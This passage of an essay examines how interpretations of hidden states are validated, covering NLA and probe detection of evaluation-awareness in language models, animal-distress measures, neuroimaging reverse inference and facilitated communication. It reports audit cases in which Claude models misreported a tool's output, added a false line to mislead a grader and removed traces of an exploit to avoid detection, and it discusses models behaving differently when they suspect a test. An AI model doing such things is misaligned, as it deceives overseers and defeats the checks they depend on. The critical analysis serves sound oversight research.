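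But the form of the question cannot fully explain why the symbol appeared. Stating that the interaction was not an evaluation almost eliminated the symbol on MMLU, although the questions stayed the same. That statement also mentions evaluations, so if the symbol only tracked the topic, its use should not have fallen. Researchers could test whether the same statement lowers the NLA's score on Claude. If the score did not fall, the result would be hard to interpret, since Claude might not believe the statement or might find it suspicious.

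The statement about deployment barely reduced the symbol on MMLU, but this weak result may reflect a problem with the theory rather than the measure. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that a model can be deployed and under evaluation at once. If so, the statement was little evidence that the model was not being evaluated.

Their steering results weaken the case for Claude's NLA score more directly. They built a vector from contrasting prompts about evaluation and deployment. Steering towards evaluation raised the symbol's frequency on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering towards deployment lowered it to 0.2%. They then used a vector of the same kind to predict from the model's activations which responses would contain the symbol. Its median separation score over four sets of prompts was 0.485, where 0.5 is guessing. A direction that changes behaviour under steering may not be where the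 state shows up naturally. An NLA could likewise describe an added vector correctly and miss a suspicion that arises without one.

Other detectors did somewhat better. The best probe had a median of 0.661, the best activation oracle reading 0.632, and the best reading from the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words, 0.717. Each is the best of at least ten variants, so selection inflates these scores. None of these detectors was reliable across all four sets of prompts.

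Some of these failures might not be due to the detectors. They read the activations before the symbol appeared, and the model may sometimes have recognised an evaluation only later. The symbol is also an imperfect label, because in two sets of agentic tasks it appeared less than 7% of the time even when the system prompt stated that the task was an evaluation. The study covered one trained model and did not include an NLA.

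### Combining measures of animal emotion

Animal-welfare researchers have used construct validation for longer, since they have no text to read or activations to edit. *Assessing laboratory animal welfare* (Mason, 2026) sets out five ways to check whether something measurable reflects a bad feeling.

| Check | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the sign in people who report the feeling | Drooling and groaning as signs of nausea in dogs | Dogs and people share the relevant biology |
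| Expose animals to something they avoid | Zebrafish stay still more in tanks they dislike | Avoidance reflects a bad feeling |
| Expose them to something that would threaten survival or breeding in the wild | Mice that lose their mother early mouth the cage bars more | Animals evolved to feel bad about such threats |
| Give a drug that alters mood | Anti-anxiety drugs reduce the time rats spend in the enclosed arms of a maze | The drug affects feelings as expected |
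| Compare with an established sign | Pained facial expressions accompany tooth-grinding and lameness | The established sign is valid |

Passing several different checks is stronger evidence than passing the same one repeatedly, because each check rests on a different assumption, and any of these assumptions can fail for a particular species. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* points out that polar bears and male emperor penguins go through long fasts every year as part of their normal lives, so a long fast can't be assumed to make them miserable.

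Researchers combine behaviour, physiology and calls partly because these reveal different things. In pigs, the frequency of distress and contact calls correlates with physiological arousal. If a pig's calls and heart rate both suggest excitement, the evidence for arousal is stronger, but the cause could be either food or fear.

A judgement bias test can help with that question by measuring choice. An animal learns that one signal predicts something good and another something bad, and then meets an ambiguous signal. An animal in a better mood should more often act as though something good is coming, as people do. Researchers have used such tests in macaques, dogs, pigs and rats. Together, the calls, heart rate and choice would support a claim such as "excited and in a good mood" that none of them could support alone.

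Measures of animal distress often disagree, even when researchers have good reason to expect it. In *The Predictive Accuracy of Methods Commonly Used for Evaluating Animal Distress*, Leitner, Thämlitz and colleagues (2026) compared body weight, nest-building, burrowing, and observers' scores for signs such as posture and fur condition across ten data sets on mice. They chose a cut-off for each measure in one data set and applied it to others with the same procedure or disease.

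After bile-duct surgery, which causes moderate to severe distress, body weight classified mice correctly at least 86% of the time, and the observers' score did so at least 96% of the time. In chronic pancreatitis, which causes milder distress, the minimum accuracy was 56% for body weight, 50% for the observers' score and 19% for nest-building.

Part of the poor performance under mild distress may come from wrong labels. Leitner and colleagues counted every mouse as distressed at each stage after a procedure, including late in recovery from surgery. By then, observers scored every mouse with an implanted transmitter at zero. The score may have missed their distress, or the mice may have recovered, in which case the label was wrong.

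Correlations between the four measures were generally weak, and some changed direction between data sets. Timing explains part of this, since observers scored the mice about half an hour after a procedure, burrowing and nest-building came later, and weighing the next day. Some measures also have an upper limit. For example, a mouse can remove at most the 200 grams of food pellets in the burrowing tube, so very active mice all get the same result.

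Measures can be useful even if they correlate only weakly with each other. If every mouse is similarly distressed after surgery, the remaining differences between mice may be mostly random, even though each measure clearly separates the days before surgery from the day after.

Given the disagreement, Leitner and colleagues recommend analyses that combine several measures. Mason adds that researchers need to know beforehand when each measure fails. For instance, a suffering animal can keep a normal weight if fluid builds up in its abdomen or it moves less. Its hunched posture should then count for much more than its weight, and a simple average of the two would hide the problem. Researchers have not yet agreed on a combination that gives the true severity of an animal's suffering.

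### Why an active brain region does not name a mental state

Brain researchers also risk reading a state directly from its sign. Pictures of frightened faces reliably activate the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. But as *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* explains, learning, surprise and attention activate it too, so an active amygdala doesn't by itself show that someone is afraid.

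Inferring a mental process from brain activity is called reverse inference. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, argued that it is not logically valid but can still provide some evidence. How much depends on how selective the region is, meaning how rarely it is active without the process. Bayes' theorem makes this exact:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

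In an invented example, a region is active in 80% of tasks that cause fear and 40% of tasks that do not. If the probability of fear was 10% beforehand, seeing the region active raises it only to 18%. If the region were active in just 5% of the other tasks, the same observation would raise it to 64%. Better scans would not make the activity stronger evidence of fear in the first case, because the region really is active in many tasks that do not cause fear.

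*Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* emphasises that the prior probability of a mental state depends on the task. Amygdala activity is better evidence of fear in someone watching a snake approach than in someone doing a crossword.

Researchers made this mistake for years with the anterior cingulate cortex. Early studies found that it responded to mental conflict, such as choosing between competing answers, and many later papers took its activity as a sign of conflict. But effort also activates the area, even without conflict. *When fixing problems kills personal development* recounts this episode but argues that rejecting every reverse inference would be too pessimistic.

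A pattern across the whole brain may be more selective than any single region. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* describes the hope that decoders trained on many kinds of task can make reverse inference more reliable. Such a decoder must still be tested on processes that resemble the one of interest, because a decoder that separates fear from arithmetic may be unable to separate fear from surprise.

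Construct validation also involves predicting how a state should change. If activity reflects fear, it should fall as a person gets used to a harmless spider, and it should stay low when something surprising but pleasant happens. Owen's tennis test worked partly because the activity had to begin on an instruction and last until the next one.

The same caution applies to activations. An NLA may correctly detect that a model is representing evaluations, but models also represent evaluations when they write about them, recognise a question's format or help someone design one.

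### When agreement between methods counts for little

Researchers often support an account by showing that a second method gives the same result. This helps only if the two methods are unlikely to make the same mistake.

Suppose two methods each flag 80% of cases where a state is present and 20% of cases where it is absent, so a flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 4. If their errors are unrelated, both will flag 64% of cases where the state is present and 4% of cases where it is absent, so a flag from both has a ratio of 16. If they always give the same answer, the ratio stays at 4, because the second method adds nothing. If their answers have a correlation of 0.5 both when the state is present and when it is absent, the two percentages are 72% and 12%, which gives a ratio of 6.

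Methods can share mistakes for several reasons, of which shared labels are the easiest to overlook. Two classifiers of goat calls may use different algorithms and still make the same errors if both learned from the same people's labels. Six of the ten probes that Donnelly and colleagues tested learned from one judge model's labels, so agreement among them might show only that they had learned that judge's standard.

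Two measures can also agree because one includes the other. In the mouse study, most of the significant correlations were between the observers' score and either body weight or nest-building. But the observers' score includes weight loss, so part of its correlation with body weight comes from that overlap.

Methods tested on the same data can agree because they all rely on the same irrelevant cue. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' sets of reasoning problems, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with a separation score of 0.973. Probes, the Jacobian Lens and activation oracles could all score well on this set by detecting the first word, and their agreement would then look like evidence of a state that none of them had detected.

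The influence of a shared base model is harder to rule out. Donnelly and colleagues' oracle was an adapted copy of Qwen. With the adaptation switched off, the best of the same 18 readings still reached 0.580, compared with 0.632 for the oracle. Much of the oracle's performance may therefore have come from the base model's own associations.

The checks on Claude's NLA had several such links. Its verbalizer and reconstructor both began as copies of Claude Opus 4.6 and first learned from summaries written by another Claude model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these summaries introduce unknown biases. Claude also rewrote the evaluation prompts to be more realistic, and a separate Claude grader judged whether they were.

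If Claude models share an idea of what a test looks like, that idea could shape the rewritten prompts, the judgement that they are realistic, and the NLA's descriptions. The score would then fall as predicted even if the model's belief had not changed. The 186 descriptions marked by hand do not address this, because they show that the grader read the descriptions as a person would, not that they were true. People or an unrelated model could write the realistic prompts instead, which would remove the shared idea's influence on the prompts, though not on the judgement or the descriptions.

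Combining methods with different weaknesses would help more than adding another NLA. Asking Claude afterwards whether it had been in an evaluation works only if it answers honestly, and the question may prompt a conclusion it had not reached earlier. A linear probe produces no text that could contain an invented story, but it may detect the topic instead of the belief. All three methods could still be misled by a prompt that merely looks like a test, so researchers need to compare them on cases such as the pasted homework question, where the text looks like a test but the model has good reason to think it is not being tested.

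## What happened when such accounts were relied on

People often act on an account of someone's inner state before anyone has tested it. The longest record of the consequences comes from facilitated communication, which involves no AI. A facilitator supports the hand or arm of a person who speaks little or not at all while that person points to letters to spell words. Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Australia in the 1970s, and it spread through the United States in the early 1990s. People diagnosed with severe intellectual disability appeared to write fluent letters and poems, and many parents and teachers believed the words were the disabled person's own.

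### Who was choosing the letters

Researchers tested who was choosing the letters by showing one picture to the disabled person and one to the facilitator. Neither could see the other's picture. Suppose the disabled person saw a cup and the facilitator saw a shoe. If the disabled person was choosing the letters, they should spell "cup", whereas "shoe" could only have come from the facilitator.

In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues ran this test with 12 autistic people at an institution in New York and nine facilitators. The typed answers were correct only when the autistic person and the facilitator had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, the typed word was often the name of the facilitator's picture. The facilitators were sincere and guided the hand without realising it, much as Clever Hans's questioners had cued the horse.

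Systematic reviews reached the same conclusion. *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), written for an international society concerned with communication aids, concluded that facilitators wrote the messages. *Systematic Review of Facilitated Communication 2014–2018 Finds No New Evidence* (Hemsley and Bryant, 2018) found no study from those years showing that the disabled person wrote them.

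In newer versions, called the rapid prompting method and spelling to communicate, the facilitator holds up a letter board and encourages the person with words or gestures, without touching their hand. In *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, Schlosser, Howard and colleagues (2026) looked for controlled tests of who writes these messages and found none. According to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*, 5,856 published studies mentioned the methods.

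The evidence against the newer methods is weaker than the evidence against the original one, because a review that finds no eligible studies does not show that facilitators write the messages. One study included blinded tests with a mother and her son and found no sign that the messages were his. It was never published in a journal because the mother withdrew her consent in 2018, saying that her identity had been compromised. Schlosser and colleagues recommend not using the methods until independent tests show that they work, but more than 100 clinics and schools now teach them.

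### The defenders' replies

Advocates of facilitated communication argue that picture tests are unethical and that people fail them because they are anxious. Anxiety could explain a blank or a wrong letter, but it is a poor explanation for why someone who sees a cup spells "shoe" when only the facilitator has seen a shoe.

Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, told The Transmitter that the review's criteria were too narrow and excluded standard methods such as eye tracking. In a 2020 study, Jaswal and colleagues found that people using a letter board usually looked at a letter before they pointed to it. This is evidence against random pointing, but the person holding the board could still have prompted the look. Testing the user with a picture hidden from that person would settle the matter. Jaswal has also reported that letter-board users can have basic literacy skills,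 which would make it more plausible that they write the messages but would not show that they wrote any particular one.

Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, a site that defends the methods, points to the critics' professional interests, for example in competing communication devices. Such interests are a reason to have independent researchers run the test, and Schlosser and colleagues ask for this.

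The most persuasive reply comes from David Amaral, a psychiatry professor at the University of California, Davis, who thinks that a minority may benefit, particularly those who later learn to spell without help. He considers picture tests a reasonable way to find them, if enough people take part to show for whom the method works.

### Accusations and lost voices

In 1992 Janyce Boynton, a speech therapist in Maine, was using facilitated communication with a teenage student when the typed messages began to include accusations of sexual abuse against the girl's family. The authorities removed the girl from her home. Howard Shane, a communication specialist, then tested the pair by showing them different pictures, and the typed answers matched what Boynton had seen. Boynton accepted the result, gave up the method and later became one of its leading critics.

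Similar cases kept occurring long after the tests. *Site bibliography*, a reading list on a critics' website, includes a 2018 Washington Post report about a Florida father whom police wrongly arrested for raping his son. He could not see his family for months before he was cleared.

Most of the harm is probably less visible. *Whose Voice Is It?*, from the same website, cites a 2026 statement in which the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities warns that these methods can take away people's own voices and displace communication aids that work. A child who spends years at a letter board with a facilitator may never get a device they could use alone.

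### How far the comparison with machines goes

A facilitator and a machine interpreter can fail in the same way, by producing fluent language from their own expectations. The result fits the situation well enough to convince people who know the subject. The picture test and the experiment in which Jo and colleagues replaced EEG with noise both check whether the words change when only the subject's information changes.

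The words in facilitated communication came from a human facilitator who usually knew the person well and often guessed correctly what they wanted, which made the messages more convincing than a stranger's would have been. Boynton, a facilitator, could also learn from a failed test and stop. A language model's predictions come from its training, and one model may serve millions of people, so the same mistake can affect many of them at once.

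Machines are also much easier to test, because researchers can remove the signal from an interpreter thousands of times without needing anyone's consent or making anyone anxious. The history of facilitated communication therefore gives no estimate of how often machine interpreters confabulate, but it shows that sincere people who care about the subject can rely on false accounts for years without noticing.

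### A model that answered in Russian

Developers now use verbalizers when auditing models before release. Anthropic described two such cases in February 2026 in the system card, or accompanying report, for Claude Opus 4.6. One involved the early version that answered some English messages in Russian or another language.

The message that mentioned vodka began "Mom is sleeping in the next room". An activation oracle's description already referred to Russian at "next", seven words before "vodka". At "sitting", the description referred to "broken English, likely translated from Russian". A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia also became active at "next". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five conversations, in each of which the model had switched to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it, and they report that mentions of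 other foreign languages stayed near zero. An interpreter that tended to mention Russian regardless of the text would have failed this check.

Because of the early timing, the researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found training examples of this kind.

This is the strongest confirmation in the published audits, because the training files exist independently of the verbalizer. The word "translated" in the description also matches an unusual detail of the faulty examples. A model trained on them would do better if it could guess a prompt's original language from slight traces of translation.

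The confirmation still has gaps. The description called the message broken, but it was in ordinary, fluent English. The verbalizer may have learned from the same faulty examples, and a resulting bias toward inferring translation could have shaped the description. The description would still point to the fault, but it would be weaker evidence about this particular activation. Finding the examples also does not prove that they caused the switching. Training a copy of the model without them would test that directly.

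An auditor might also have found the fault without a verbalizer, since a model that answers in the wrong language is an obvious reason to check its training data for mismatched languages. But if the search had found nothing, the account would still have been hard to reject, because a small set of examples is easy to miss in a very large collection.

### A wrong report that looked like deception

In the other case, the rigged calculation, a tool returned 492, but Opus 4.6 reported that it had returned 491, the correct answer. The first internal signals the researchers examined included features related to deception, so they investigated whether the model had meant to mislead the user.

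The attribution graph pointed to a more innocent explanation, in which the answer the model had already computed outweighed the tool's. The deception features became active only after the model had written the number. Anthropic concluded that the model had not planned to deceive anyone but registered afterwards that its report was misleading.

Someone with only the verbalizer's output could easily have reached a harsher verdict. Just after "491", the activation oracle produced "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response". In another description, the assistant was giving "a subtly wrong answer", but 491 was the right answer to the sum. Only the claim about the tool was false.

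The researchers let the model continue the conversation as the user, and it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" They took this as further evidence that the model recognised the discrepancy. The replies are suggestive, but the model could also have written them because users often question results.

Attribution graphs and verbalizers are different methods, so their agreement is useful, but an attribution graph is still an interpretation of the model's internals. The tool's log confirms only that the report was false. Researchers could test the explanation further by preventing the model from calculating the answer in advance, for instance by using a sum too hard for the model to do without the tool. If the explanation is right, the model should then report whatever the tool returns.

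### Later audits and their unconfirmed motives

According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, developers now commonly use NLAs in audits before release. In these later cases, outside records mostly confirm what a model did, while its reason for doing so comes from the NLA.

| Account | What an independent record confirms | What nobody has confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 took an English writer for a Russian speaker | Matching faulty examples in the training data | That those examples caused the reply |
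| Opus 4.6 reported its own answer in place of the tool's | The tool returned a different number | That the model regarded its report as deceptive |
| Claude Mythos Preview added a false "no macro" line to mislead a grader | The program used a macro | That misleading a grader was the purpose |
| An early Mythos Preview removed traces of an exploit to avoid detection | The model wrote the exploit and removed the evidence | That avoiding detection was the purpose |
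| Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned about a grader during training | Neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading | That it reasoned about a grader at all |

The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the descriptions in the macro case included "compliance marker to signal to potential checkers". That account is plausible, and a false line in a program is a fault whatever its purpose. But the model might have added the line because programs often state which rules they follow. Researchers could run the same task many times, with and without a credible statement that nobody will check the program. If the line appeared equally often either way, the account would lose much of its support.

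Karvonen and colleagues report that a complete investigation of this kind, with 5 to 15 edits to a prompt, costs about $1 to $2. In one, a model had invented a file name for a tool. When the investigator removed an instruction to reply with "NO other text", the model reported that the file was missing. An NLA might have accurately described the invented file name but left out the instruction that caused the model to invent it.

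Auditors can also rely on what an interpreter does not find. Opus 4.6 refused to help a researcher disguise safety tests so that a model could not recognise them, objecting that this would undermine the tests. The disguise was meant to improve the tests, so Anthropic's staff wondered whether the model was hiding its real reason for refusing. They found no sign of concealment in its internal features beyond what the request itself had activated, and concluded that the model really regarded the task as harmful.

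That conclusion depends on how reliably the tools would reveal a cover story if there were one. Researchers could test this by planting a false excuse in a model and checking whether the tools reveal it. One of the oracle's descriptions mentioned "creating malware/backdoor code", which the user had not requested, so the oracle was not especially accurate even about the text.

Published cases probably make verbalizers look more useful than they are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that running an NLA on every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, so auditors must choose which passages to read, and they then write about the investigations that produced findings. A count of all investigations, including those in which the descriptions misled researchers, would show how much to expect from the next one.

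### Translators for cats and dogs

Pet owners can already buy the kind of translator that whale researchers are still trying to build. MeowTalk, a phone app launched in 2020, displays a translation when a cat meows. Its Apple App Store listing, Island Storm Labs' *MeowTalk Cat Translator*, describes it as "science-backed" and says it will help owners understand a cat's "every mood and need".

The app is based on real but much narrower research. Kinship's *MeowTalk App Claims to Be Able to Translate Your Cat’s Meows* traces it to a 2019 study of 21 cats in three situations: waiting for food, being brushed, and alone in an unfamiliar place. Scientific American's *What Is Your Cat Trying to Say?* reports that the researchers' system correctly identified up to 96% of new meows, judged against labels people had assigned from the circumstances. Distinguishing three situations falls far short of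 translating every mood, and a computer scientist quoted in MultiLingual's *“Animal translation” generates media buzz* said many of the translations are "creatively presented".

Users can rate each translation, which supposedly makes the app more accurate, but an owner can judge only whether a translation seems to fit. If the developers train on these ratings, the app will get better at producing translations that owners find convincing, whether or not the translations are correct. Mixing in unlabelled translations of another cat's meows would show whether owners rate those just as highly.

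The Chinese start-up Meng Xiaoyi claims that its PettiChat collar is 94.6% accurate. IBTimes UK's *Chinese AI Pet Translator Claims 95% Accuracy* reports that the company had taken more than 10,000 reservations at 799 yuan ($118) without releasing any peer-reviewed data. HotHardware's *AI Pet Translator* adds that the collar is supposed to turn human speech into animal sounds.

Accuracy has to be measured against right answers, and nobody has a set of correct translations of barks. The 94.6% might measure agreement with people's labels for a few situations, as in the cat research. The figure has no clear meaning until the company publishes the labels, the number of situations and the animals it tested.

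In a 2025 Guardian article republished by El.kz, Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who directs a centre for animal sentience at the London School of Economics, warned that AI often makes up responses that please the user and that this "could be a disaster if applied to pets' welfare". Many owners want to hear that their dog is content when left alone. A translation app could tell them so even if the dog had separation anxiety, and they might then leave it alone for longer. A camera would be a better guide, because owners can recognise pacing, howling and scratching at the door without a translation.

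### What the sceptical scientists object to

*Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?* (bdnews24, 2026) summarises a September 2026 Guardian report in which several leading researchers expressed doubts about using AI to talk to animals. Stephanie King, who studies dolphins at the University of Bristol, called talk of "cracking" or "decoding" animal language misleading. The elephant researcher Joyce Poole found the goal of talking to animals "kind of gimmicky". Luke Rendell, a marine mammal researcher at the University of St Andrews, said the hype had outpaced the science.

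Their own papers show that they do not object to the methods themselves. Poole is an author of the 2024 elephant study, which combined machine learning with playback. In 2013 King and Vincent Janik played dolphins synthetic copies of signature whistles, which identify individuals. The dolphins tended to answer copies of their own whistle but not copies of others' whistles. Each study tested a limited claim that the animals' behaviour could contradict, unlike the claim that "AI will let us speak dolphin".

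Rendell also warned that earlier overstatement had damaged the field. The Conversation's *Are we really about to talk to whales?* gives the example of John Lilly, who claimed on weak evidence that dolphins had a complex language. The essay argues that his claims drew attention away from the real discovery of signature whistles for far too long.

In *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals*, Pilcher (2026) is more hopeful and expects meaningful conversation with animals before long. But the article also describes a reason for caution from research on dogs that press buttons to play recorded words. Many dogs responded appropriately to a word whether their owner or a stranger pressed the button, so they were not just following their owner's cues. Critics reply that this does not show what the word means to the dog. It also does not show what a dog intends when it presses a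 button itself, and the owner chose which words were available.

### Who pays for a wrong account

In facilitated communication, the disabled person was harmed most and was the least able to complain, because any complaint would have gone through the facilitator. Relatives accused in the messages had a strong reason to demand a test, and could sometimes get a court to order one. When the messages were affectionate or impressive, nobody involved had a reason to check them, so the errors people discovered were mainly those that harmed someone able to challenge them.

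A false translation can harm the pet, while the seller risks little more than a refund. The owner has years of experience with the animal and access to a vet, and so is well placed to notice a mistake, but may look less carefully after receiving a comforting translation. On a farm, sick or overheated hens may lay fewer eggs, which gives the farmer both a record and a financial reason to question a reassuring account. Neither helps the farmer detect suffering that does not reduce production.

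With language models, the harm depends on the direction of the error. If an audit wrongly attributes deception to a model, the developer may waste time or train away harmless behaviour. If it wrongly clears a model, users and the public bear the risk. The developer's staff are best placed to notice such errors because they have the training data and can rerun the model, but their employer also wants to release it. Outside researchers have found many of the known faults in NLAs by studying versions released for open models, but they cannot search Claude's training data for the faulty translations or repeat the audits that cite its NLAs.
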